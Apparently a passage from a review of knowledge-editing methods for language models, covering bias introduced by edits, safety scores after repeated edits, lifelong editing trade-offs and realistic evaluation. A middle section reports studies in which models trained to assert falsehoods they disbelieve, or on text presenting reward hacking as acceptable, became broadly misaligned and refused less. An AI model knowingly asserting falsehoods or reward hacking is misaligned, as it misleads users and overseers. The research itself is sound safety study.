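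After edits to gender, the average for sexism was 0.51. After edits to citizenship, it was 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for the insertion of religion, 0.06 for racism and 0.05 for classism. All five increases were statistically significant at the 5% level. About one of the 21 comparisons would reach that level by chance, so the smallest increases are less certain than the increase for sexism.

Edits to field of work produced no significant increase in any flaw. If MEMIT had simply made GPT-J's writing worse, these passages should have become more offensive too, so the content of the edit evidently mattered.

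Some of the text was both offensive and incoherent. After an edit changed the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow's gender to female, GPT-J described him as "a female cat". Halevy and colleagues found that the model often called people animals or objects after such edits. After another edit changed the mathematician Michel Chasles's citizenship to stateless, GPT-J wrote that he was a legal concept that emerged after the Holocaust.

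Most of the gender edits changed men to women, and most of the citizenship edits replaced a European country with one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. For most gender edits, the annotators therefore compared passages about a man with passages that treated him as a woman. If the unedited GPT-J already wrote worse passages about real women, the edit may have exposed an existing prejudice without strengthening it. Comparing the edited model's passages with the unedited model's passages about female physicists would help show whether the edit strengthened the prejudice. Either way, someone who used such an edit to record a transgender woman's gender could get dehumanizing text about her.

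Editing has also gone wrong when used to reduce bias. *LFTF* (2025) reports using ROME, MEND and MEMIT for this purpose on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Before editing, the model continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 53% of the time and "he" 2% of the time. Afterward, the probability of "she" was 0% and that of "he" was 100%. These methods are designed to make one answer the most likely, but the goal here was to make two answers about equally likely.

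### Truthfulness and toxicity after many edits

Li and colleagues included two safety tests in their study of repeated edits. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The version of ToxiGen they used has 940 statements that the model must classify as hateful or not. The edits came from CounterFact, so they were false but mostly harmless.

The table shows the results for two instruction-tuned models, with MMLU for comparison:

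| Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B Instruct, ROME** | | | |
| 0 | 39.2% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 38.7% | 47.4% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% | 45.0% | 41.2% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| **Mistral 7B Instruct, MEMIT** | | | |
| 20 | 39.2% | 49.1% | 53.6% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 47.7% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 23.5% | 58.4% | 0% |
| **Llama 2 7B Chat, MEMIT** | | | |
| 0 | 30.2% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
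| 20 | 30.0% | 50.2% | 47.0% |
| 50 | 28.2% | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 24.7% | 49.0% | 44.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. In Mistral, though, truthfulness fell sharply only when the MMLU score did. The apparent gains on ToxiGen after 100 edits also came from damaged models, and Li and colleagues attribute these gains to the edits disrupting the model's knowledge.

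A ruined model can still get a score on these two tests because they compare the probabilities of fixed answers, whereas MMLU required the model to write an answer. Several ruined models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models gave every statement one label and the rest gave every statement the other. The unedited models scored near or below 50%, so ToxiGen could hardly have detected a loss of safety.

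Llama 2 Chat is a partial exception. After 100 MEMIT edits, it lost 5.5 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.3 on MMLU. The base version of Llama 2 similarly fell from 25.2% to 19.2% on TruthfulQA while losing less than two points on MMLU. Arithmetic also declined in both versions, so the drop on TruthfulQA could still be an early sign of collapse. Repeating the test with true facts from zsRE would show whether writing falsehoods into the model contributed to the drop.

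Neither test asks a model to refuse anything, so these results cannot show whether refusals fell because of the edited facts or because the model was breaking down. No published study appears to have measured refusals after harmless fact edits in models from 2025 or 2026.

### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

Separate research on emergent misalignment suggests that false facts could change a model's behavior even when it keeps its abilities. In emergent misalignment, harmful behavior spreads to unrelated topics after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples. Early demonstrations used harmful training data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice.

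*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless but false data can have the same effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. For each subject, they prepared five sets of wrong answers, ranging from mildly wrong to absurd, and a control set of correct answers. In examples written by a smaller model, a mild error was that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and an absurd one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

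They then asked the models two sets of questions unrelated to the training data. One came from Betley and colleagues, who first described emergent misalignment in 2025, and the other from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Among models trained on mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to the Betley questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had believed the training answers less, with correlations above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI ones. But each subject had only five levels of wrongness, so any steady rise would produce a high correlation.

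The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this internal inconsistency and propose that it causes the misalignment. The models kept most of their general knowledge, apart from modest MMLU losses after some of the trivia training. Similar results appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B.

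The smaller Qwen model, however, had already stopped refusing after training on the mildest errors, so refusals did not decline steadily as the errors became more serious. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when users do not intend it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by contrast, found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning it on obviously incorrect advice. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail. Much of this advice could hurt someone, unlike a wrong answer about cooking times, so its harmfulness may have mattered more than whether the model disbelieved it. Still, the result shows that misalignment does not always increase with how wrong the answers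 are.

### One false fact at a time

The second experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues is closer to knowledge editing. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B on one false fact each, such as Britain having voted to stay in the European Union. They used 12 false facts, and in each case the original model clearly represented the true version as true. Candidates that failed this check concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had no old belief to contradict.

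For each fact, the researchers wrote 120 questions that did not presuppose either version of events. Some were directly about the outcome, and others involved its consequences, such as planning a trip from London to Paris. Qwen wrote the training answers itself under a system prompt that told it to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The researchers removed this prompt before training, so the fine-tuning data contained only questions and answers. Control models trained on answers based on the true version gave concerning answers at the same rate as the original model.

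To measure how far each model still believed the truth, they applied a truthfulness probe to its internal activations. If $s$ is the probe's score for a statement, the surviving belief in the true fact is

$$\frac{\text{mean}(s_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(s_{\text{false}})}{\text{sd}(s_{\text{unrelated}})}$$

A large positive value means the probe still scores the true statements as more truthful than the false ones, and a negative value means the reverse.

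All the models asserted their false facts on new questions, but the models with more surviving belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 for the Betley questions and 0.77 for the AISI questions. The model trained on a falsehood about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted, and the 0.96 figure appears to leave it out.

A damaged model can look misaligned, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested the general abilities of models trained on two of the facts, Brexit and Germany's legalization of cannabis, with one training run for each version. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. The models trained on false answers followed instructions less well, scoring five to eight points below the controls on IFEval. That loss is too small to suggest collapse, but they did not run these tests for the other ten facts.

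They also measured compliance with harmful requests on the same two facts. The average harm score rose from 0.020 in the control to 0.042 for Brexit but fell from 0.038 to 0.018 for cannabis. Training on a false fact therefore did not consistently weaken refusals, and all four scores were close to the bottom of the scale.

The correlation alone does not show that surviving belief causes misalignment, because basic facts, such as which ocean is the largest, may both be harder to displace and produce stranger answers when reversed. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this training makes true and false statements harder to separate inside a model. If the probe measures a surviving belief near zero, that could therefore mean that the model represents truth less clearly, rather than that it has accepted the new fact.

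Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reduced the risk of such a length effect by requesting the same mix of lengths and styles for true and false answers.

### The same falsehood told as a story

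A better test of the role of belief keeps the false fact the same and changes how the model learns it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues created a second set of false answers for each of the 12 facts. This time the system prompt described a world in which the false version had happened, explained its consequences, and told the model that it knew this version to be true. They again removed the prompt before training.

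This coherent story produced less misalignment than the instruction to assert a falsehood on 11 of the 12 facts. For the other fact, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on the AISI questions, but the story produced less misalignment on the Betley questions. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and was almost zero for three facts, including one about the writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

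After training on the story, most models represented the false version as more truthful than the true one. This fits work by Slocum and colleagues on what makes synthetic documents good at implanting facts. They had Claude revise a set of poor documents, and the results improved substantially when the revisions made the documents more consistent with the story and more direct about its claims. Greater realism helped much less, and citing real people and institutions made little difference.

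Belief does not explain the whole gap, however, because models trained on the story were less misaligned even at the same level of surviving belief. Another difference is that Qwen had been instructed to deceive when it wrote one set of answers. Traces of that instruction might remain in the text and teach models trained on it to deceive.

There is some evidence of such traces. The researchers compared the two sets of answers for seven facts using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with character traits. The answers written under the instruction scored higher on sycophancy for every fact. However, a classifier based on word counts found few traces that carried over between facts. After training on six facts, it correctly classified only 59.6% of answers about the seventh, compared with 50% for guessing.

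Ordinary safety filters would not have caught either set. Llama Guard 4, a classifier for harmful text, flagged at most about 2% of the answers for any fact, and GPT-4o flagged about 1%. The same filters flagged at least three quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favorably, but they still became strongly misaligned when later training taught them to do it. Jose and Stastny found that such documents could predictably guide what a model learned later when they added new associations, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override old ones. A model's stated view may therefore be a poor guide to which associations still influence its behavior.

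### Whether locate-then-edit could have the same effect

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on question-and-answer pairs using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. They did not test locate-then-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. No published study appears to have tested these methods for emergent misalignment, so any link is conjecture.

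There may be a link, because these edits seem to produce the same inconsistency. In Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth, AlphaEdit often made a model state a false fact without making its internal activations represent that fact as true. If asserting a fact while representing the opposite is enough to cause misalignment, an AlphaEdit edit should cause it too, possibly more than training on documents does.

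But the inconsistency may matter only because of how fine-tuning creates it. LoRA training teaches the model to write many confident false answers, and one way to fit all of them is to become generally more likely to state falsehoods. ROME is less likely to cause such a change because each edit targets one short answer about one subject.

A direct test could use AlphaEdit to write each of the 12 false facts from *Knowingly Wrong* into Qwen3.6-27B. After confirming that the model asserts the false fact, an experimenter could use the paper's probe and questions to measure whether it still believes the truth and whether it has become misaligned. If the edited models still believe the truth but do not become misaligned, internal inconsistency alone is not enough to cause misalignment.

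Large numbers of edits would need a separate test, because many small overlaps could add up to a general change. CounterFact edits are false and zsRE edits are mostly true, so comparing them could show whether falsehood matters, if the edits are equally large and general abilities survive in both. Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent method would suit this test because it largely preserves general abilities over long sequences of edits.

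## Reliability, generalization and locality in lifelong editing

In lifelong editing, even a tiny error rate per edit adds up. Suppose each edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the answer to a given unrelated prompt. After 100 independent edits, about 1% of such answers have changed. After 10,000 edits, the share is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%. An editing method can reduce this risk by making each edit apply to fewer prompts, but it will then miss more rewordings. It can also make smaller changes to the model, but some edits will then fail. Reliability, generalization and locality therefore conflict more as edits accumulate, and methods differ in which of the three they sacrifice.

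### GRACE

Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced GRACE in 2023. It leaves the model's weights alone and attaches a lookup table to one layer. Each entry holds a key, a replacement vector and a radius. Unlike ROME's keys, which represent a subject, these keys represent a prompt. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, describe the procedure:

1. To store an edit, GRACE runs the prompt through the model and records the activation at the chosen layer as the key.
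2. It uses gradient descent to find a replacement vector that makes the model give the new answer.
3. For each later prompt, it measures the distance between the prompt's activation and every stored key. If the activation lies within an entry's radius, GRACE substitutes that entry's replacement vector. Otherwise the model runs as it did before editing.
4. As more edits arrive, GRACE adds entries, shrinks their radii or merges them.

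The radius is hard to choose. Suppose, for example, that three rewordings lie at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from a stored edit, and three unrelated prompts lie at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4.

| Radius | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.55 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 1.0 | 3/3 | 1/3 |

No radius gives a perfect score on both generalization and locality, because it would have to be at least 0.9 to include every rewording and less than 0.6 to exclude every unrelated prompt. The edited prompt is at distance zero, so reliability is perfect at any radius and does not reveal the problem.

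GRACE behaves as if its radius were very small. After 1,000 zsRE edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Fang and colleagues measured 99% reliability and 100% locality, but only 5% generalization. The scores were almost the same after 10,000 edits, so crowding in the table did not cause the low generalization.

However, GRACE's reliability may depend on the implementation. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, tested it on the same model with 743 zsRE facts and found a reliability of at most 38%.

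### WISE

WISE, from 2024, replaces the table with a second copy of one weight matrix. It works as follows:

1. WISE copies the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward module in the middle or later layers. It writes all edits into the copy, $W_{side}$, and never changes the original.
2. It divides the edits into groups and trains each group on a different random subset of the copy's weights. Then it merges the results into a single copy.
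3. For each token of a new prompt, it computes how much the two matrices disagree about the token's key $k$:

$$\|(W_{side} - W)\,k\|$$

If this number exceeds a learned threshold, the token goes through the copy. Otherwise it goes through the original.

This rule works because editing changes the copy's output most for keys similar to the edited ones. A large difference from the original's output is therefore a sign that a prompt concerns an edited fact.

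WISE mainly loses reliability as edits accumulate. On Llama 3.1, reliability fell from 83% after 100 zsRE edits to 37% after 10,000, while locality stayed at 98% or above. Generalization was nearly as high as reliability throughout, so the edits that still worked usually worked on rewordings too. The edits share a matrix of fixed size and can interfere with each other, much as they do under ROME. On Qwen2.5 7B, the routing also became less accurate, and locality was 76% after 10,000 edits.

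### HoReN

HoReN keeps GRACE's table but compares activations by direction instead of distance. The two measures can rank prompts differently. Suppose the key is $(3, 4)$, a rewording has the activation $(6, 8)$, and an unrelated prompt has $(5, 0)$. The rewording is 5 units from the key and the unrelated prompt is about 4.5 units away, so any radius that includes the rewording also includes the unrelated prompt. But the rewording's activation has the same direction as the key, giving a cosine of 1, while the cosine for the unrelated prompt is 0.6.

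Fang and colleagues average the activations over the last part of the prompt, usually 60% of its tokens, and rescale the result to length 1. This key can reflect the relation as well as the subject, so two facts about the same person can have different keys.

Before looking for a match, HoReN moves the new prompt's vector $q$ slightly toward the stored keys it most resembles. If the rows of $K$ are the stored keys, the step is

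$$p = \text{softmax}(\beta\,qK^T), \qquad q' = \text{normalize}\big((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\text{normalize}(pK)\big)$$

with $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. The softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. A rewording should resemble one key much more than the others and move toward it. An unrelated prompt should resemble many keys about equally and hardly move. If the cosine between $q'$ and the nearest key then exceeds a threshold, 0.85 for Llama 3.1, HoReN adds that entry's vector to the layer's output.

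The step comes from Hopfield networks, which recall a stored pattern by repeatedly moving an input toward it. Fang and colleagues prove that without the damping, repeated steps bring any prompt to a weighted average of the stored keys. They argue that repeated steps would therefore pull unrelated prompts toward the stored keys too, so HoReN takes only one step.

Their comparison on 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 separates the two changes to GRACE:

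| Matching rule | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Direction only | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Direction and Hopfield step | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Hopfield step without rescaling | 96% | 75% | 7% |

The step raises generalization by a surprisingly large amount, from 33% to 93%. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a prompt that moves straight toward one key needs an initial cosine of about 0.82 to pass the threshold of 0.85, so for such a prompt the step has roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.82. This could produce the full increase only if most rewordings had initial cosines between about 0.82 and 0.85. The comparison kept the threshold fixed, so it does not show whether matching by direction with a slightly lower threshold would work as well.

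The next table compares HoReN with other editors over longer sequences. AlphaEdit and UltraEdit, a method from 2025, both change the model's weights.

| Llama 3.1 (8B), zsRE | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 1,000 edits** | | | |
| GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
| HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| UltraEdit | 88% | 86% | 54% |
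| **After 10,000 edits** | | | |
| GRACE | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| WISE | 37% | 36% | 98% |
| HoReN | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| AlphaEdit | 21% | 17% | 2% |
| UltraEdit | 86% | 84% | 42% |

HoReN's reliability and generalization stayed above 90% through 50,000 edits, while its locality gradually fell to 89%. Fang and colleagues say it is stable because adding an entry does not move the boundaries of existing ones. But each entry also covers a new region, and some unrelated prompts will fall inside it.

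The zsRE test makes routing easy because its locality questions are unrelated to the edits. In WikiBigEdit, a dataset built from Wikidata, the locality questions have the same subjects as the edited facts and involve related relations. After 3,000 of these edits, HoReN scored 75% on generalization and 63% on locality, while AlphaEdit scored 65% and 17%. Fang and colleagues partly blame the more complicated wording of the prompts.

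HoReN also has trouble when the same fact changes twice, as when a country changes its prime minister two times. If a second edit gives a different answer to the same prompt, HoReN adds an entry and keeps the old one. The layers below the table never change, so the two entries have identical keys, and nothing in the matching rule favors the newer answer. Fang and colleagues leave conflicts between edits over time to future work.

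The table also grows with every edit. On Llama 3.1, 1,000 edits add about four million numbers, or about eight million with the keys included. Answering a query takes about 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 for WISE or AlphaEdit.

### A separate LoRA module for each edit

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, store each edit as a small LoRA module instead of a single vector. Their method, SoLA, trains one module per edit and then freezes it. SoLA matches prompts to modules using keys, which are activations at a prompt's last token. For a new prompt, the first edited layer finds the nearest key and activates its module if the distance is below 0.01. The same decision applies to later edited layers. One module can have several keys, so an editor can cover more wordings without enlarging the region around each key.

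Freezing the keys avoids a problem in an earlier method, MELO, which groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centers as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that the more often the centers moved, the more often MELO retrieved the wrong module.

In a test on zsRE with a T5 model, SoLA scored 73% on the edited facts after the full sequence of edits and 99% on unedited data. GRACE scored 69% and 96%, and MELO scored 72% and 98%. The comparison did not score rewordings separately, so it does not show whether SoLA avoids GRACE's main weakness.

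Deleting a key switches off its edit and restores the original behavior. Luo and colleagues claim to be the first to achieve this. GRACE's table seems to allow it too, at least for entries that have not merged with others.

### Normalizing the updates

Some editing methods that change a model's weights keep working over long sequences of edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that two of these methods, UltraEdit and RLEdit, share a step. They call it lifelong normalization and built their own method, StableEdit, around it.

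For each edit, these methods record the input $h$ to the edited matrix and the gradient $v$, which shows how a change in the matrix's output would affect the loss. They join the two into one vector $z$ and normalize each entry using the mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of all the edits so far:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\,(\bar z_t - m_{t-1})$$

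Here $n_t$ is the number of edits in the current batch, $\bar z_t$ is their average, and $N_t$ is the total number of edits so far. In UltraEdit and StableEdit, the weight change $\Delta$ then minimizes

$$\|\Delta H - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

where $H$ holds the inputs and $V$ the normalized gradients, scaled and with their signs reversed. The second term keeps the change small.

Subtracting the mean matters because the gradients of different edits may share a large component. Suppose four edits have the gradients $(6, 0)$, $(5, 1)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(5, -1)$. These point in nearly the same direction, so their updates would add up along it. Subtracting the mean, $(5, 0)$, leaves $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, which are specific to each edit and no longer add up in one direction.

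Early edits can therefore help later ones by improving the estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Ma and colleagues tested this by applying the second half of an edit sequence both on its own and after the first half. The edits worked better after the first half. StableEdit uses this effect by making some warm-up edits before the real sequence. It also replaces the entry-by-entry scaling with full whitening, which accounts for correlations between entries.

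Ma and colleagues describe a loop in which good estimates of the gradients' mean and covariance keep the updates small and nearly perpendicular to each other. The model then changes slowly, so the estimates stay accurate. But their proofs assume that the true mean and covariance settle down over time, which is part of what the loop should explain. To support the assumption, they show that the running estimates change less and less. The formula for $m_t$ gives each new batch a smaller share of the average, so this would probably happen anyway, and the running mean could settle even if the true mean kept moving.

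Their test of removing the normalization has a similar weakness. The scores are for Mistral 7B after about 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits:

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 39.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| StableEdit | 78.9% | 72.6% | 47.4% |
| Without warm-up | 77.0% | 71.1% | 46.8% |
| Without full whitening | 75.1% | 69.6% | 45.5% |
| Without normalization | 39.1% | 38.2% | 41.6% |

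The scores in the last result are almost identical to those of the unedited model, so the edits evidently failed to take hold and did no damage, although Ma and colleagues call the result a dramatic collapse. In a related test on Llama 3, they found that updates became very small without normalization. This shows that normalization gives the updates a useful size. Showing that it also prevents damage would require testing the version without normalization at a step size large enough to write the facts.

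### What these editors give up

StableEdit and UltraEdit can write far more facts than the earlier weight-changing methods. Ma and colleagues report these scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, edited in batches of 100:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **zsRE, 20,000 edits** | | | |
| Unedited | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 81.2% | 26.3% |
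| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |
| **WikiBigEdit, 500,000 edits** | | | |
| Unedited | 24.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| UltraEdit | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| StableEdit | 72.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |

AlphaEdit does much better here than in the comparison by Fang and colleagues, where it had failed by 5,000 edits. Editing in batches of 100 may explain part of the difference.

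Locality is higher after editing with UltraEdit or StableEdit than in the unedited model. The scores evidently count correct answers rather than unchanged ones, since the unedited model would score 100% on a measure of unchanged answers. An edit can therefore improve locality by changing an unrelated answer from wrong to right. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims, StableEdit raised Llama 3's locality from 0.3% to 69.2%. The model probably learned to answer in the expected format, since the edits are very unlikely to have taught it so many unrelated facts.

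Fang and colleagues instead compared each model's output before and after editing. By that measure, UltraEdit's locality was 54% after 1,000 zsRE edits and 42% after 10,000. UltraEdit therefore does not preserve locality in the strict sense, though many of the changed answers may be better.

With both methods, Llama 3 kept roughly its original scores on five simpler tests of general language ability, including sentiment classification and inference, through 30,000 edits. StableEdit takes 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

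### Choosing layers by reinforcement learning

Another way to limit interference is to change fewer layers. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a network to RLEdit that chooses which layers to edit for each fact. RLEdit uses a hypernetwork, a small network that turns the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a weight change. It trains the hypernetwork by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of edits, with rewards for writing new facts, keeping recent ones and leaving unrelated answers alone.

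The second network reads the gradients from all the candidate layers, scores the layers and selects those with the highest scores. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{selected layers}} - r_{\text{all layers}}$$

so it gains only if editing the selected layers works better than editing all of them. If the loss is 2.0 with all layers and 1.7 with half of them, for example, the reward is 0.3.

HiEdit improved on RLEdit's performance by an average of 8.48% while changing only half the layers in each edit. Wang and colleagues based it on the hypothesis that different facts are stored in different layers. The improvement alone does not confirm this, because changing fewer weights could reduce interference whichever layers the editor chose. The evidence would be stronger if HiEdit outperformed editing a random half of the layers. Even then, the best layers to edit might not be the ones that store the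 facts, as Hase and colleagues found when they compared causal tracing with editing success.

### Preserving the model's preferences

Jung and colleagues try to keep a model from fitting the edited prompts too narrowly. Their method, GLIME, fine-tunes layers 4 to 8 on each new fact and adds three safeguards. It trains on three earlier edits at the same time, a technique called replay. It removes the part of each update that lies along directions important to earlier edits. And it trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones on general prompts unrelated to the edits, using the loss

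$$-\log \sigma\big(\log P(y^+ \mid u) - \log P(y^- \mid u)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the better answer to the prompt $u$, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

Llama 3.1 8B was tested after edits from the 3,000-case subset of a corrected version of MQuAKE were applied one by one. The model had to write each answer without help. The multiple-choice questions test whether it can use the new fact to choose among four options.

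| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Multiple choice | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 3.5% | 4.6% | 71.4% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 14.7% | 12.1% | 0% | 2.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 20.9% | 43.4% | 7.9% |
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% | 63.3% | 18.4% |
| GLIME without preference training | 82.6% | 74.5% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| GLIME without replay | 65.7% | 63.3% | 32.6% | 53.1% | 9.6% |

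Replay mainly helped the model keep earlier edits. Preference training had almost no effect on reliability, but it doubled locality and greatly raised scores on multiple-choice questions. Without it, the model scored 1.4% on these questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only failed to learn the facts should have scored closer to 25%, unless it kept choosing the old answer. Preference training may therefore have preserved the ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all, rather than knowledge of the edited facts.

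GLIME preserved general abilities about as well as AlphaEdit. Both lowered accuracy on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, from 74.8% to 71.6%, and their scores for following instructions differed by half a point. But in a longer test on zsRE, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's remained much more stable through 5,000.

### Whether routing has removed the trade-off

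HoReN comes closest to achieving reliability, generalization and locality together, but only when rewordings lie closer to the edit than unrelated prompts do. This is usually the case on zsRE but often not on WikiBigEdit, where HoReN loses both generalization and locality. A better similarity measure reduces the overlap between the two kinds of prompt. If some overlap remains, no threshold can separate them completely, so the trade-off between generalization and locality now arises in the routing rule rather than in the weights.

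This is still an improvement, because a routing error affects only the prompt that triggers it. All other prompts can use the original weights, so collapse is much less likely. When Jung and colleagues edited a model with GRACE, its scores on all five general benchmarks stayed the same. With WISE, which also keeps the original weights, the model's score for following instructions fell from 53.2% to 20.9%, which suggests that many ordinary prompts went through the edited copy.

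Successful routing reveals little about how the model stores facts, because routing is designed to override the old fact and leave it in the weights. Deleting the stored edit brings back the old answer. The router can also fail to retrieve a relevant edit, since a question about the tallest building in the world may not resemble a stored edit about the Burj Khalifa. The low multi-step scores of GRACE and WISE are consistent with this weakness, although both methods also often failed on direct questions.

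Routing can measure how the model represents prompts. HoReN's results on zsRE suggest that different wordings of a question produce activations with similar directions in a late layer. The weaker results on WikiBigEdit suggest that questions about related facts do too. But the similarity of two facts' activations doesn't establish whether the facts depend on any of the same weights.

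## What tests under realistic conditions find

Reported scores for long sequences of edits depend on how researchers test the edited model, and many tests give the model help it would not have in use. Suppose an edit should make a model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics. A common test uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts the answer one token at a time and the tester feeds it the correct token after each prediction, even if the prediction was wrong.

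If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts to write "Max Planck", the tester replaces "Max" with "Wilhelm", and the model may then continue correctly with "Conrad Röntgen". If each word is one token, the model scores two out of three on a question it would have gotten wrong. The tester also stops the model after the third word, so any words it would have added don't count against it.

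### The same edits without help

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much difference this help makes. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and edited three models of seven or eight billion parameters, each on the questions it had answered wrongly. In their realistic test, the prompt includes task instructions, the model writes until it stops by itself, and another language model judges the answer.

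The average reliability of six editing methods after single edits fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one. The new questions explain little of this drop, because reliability also fell on zsRE (from 95.6% to 43.8%) and CounterFact (from 96.5% to 55.7%).

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of the questions, changing the conditions one by one. Each column of the table includes the changes from the columns to its left. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

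| Method | Usual test | Task instructions added | Model continues from its own words | Judge replaces token matching | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

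For every method except GRACE, the largest loss came in the last column. The models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One kept repeating Röntgen's name. Another correctly named Mary Kom as a member of the Indian parliament, then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. ROME's search for a new value rewards only the tokens of the answer, so it doesn't teach the model to stop there. A reader could still find the fact in some of these outputs, so a failure in the last column is not always as bad as a wrong answer.

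GRACE lost most of its score when instructions came before the question, as expected, since its keys represent whole prompts. Without the instructions, but when the model generated text until it stopped on its own, GRACE scored 30%. Differences in testing may therefore explain why one group measured 99% reliability for GRACE on zsRE and another measured at most 38%.

The exact scores are less certain than the direction of the change. ROME scored 55.6% on QAEdit here but 69.1% in the main experiment, which used the same model and apparently the same realistic conditions.

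Sequential editing lowered the scores much further. After 1,000 single edits to Llama 3, realistic reliability was 22.9% for FT-M, 7.2% for WISE, 2.2% for GRACE, 0.1% for ROME and zero for MEMIT. Yang and colleagues used the corrected version of ROME, so the error in the released code did not cause ROME's low score. They report an average of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but the scores in their table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 3%. They did not test AlphaEdit.

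### Half a million changes from Wikidata

QAEdit corrects a model's mistakes, but editing may also have to keep a model current. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a sequence of 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight intervals, built from the differences between successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. Before editing, the five models studied, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, could not answer 82% of the questions.

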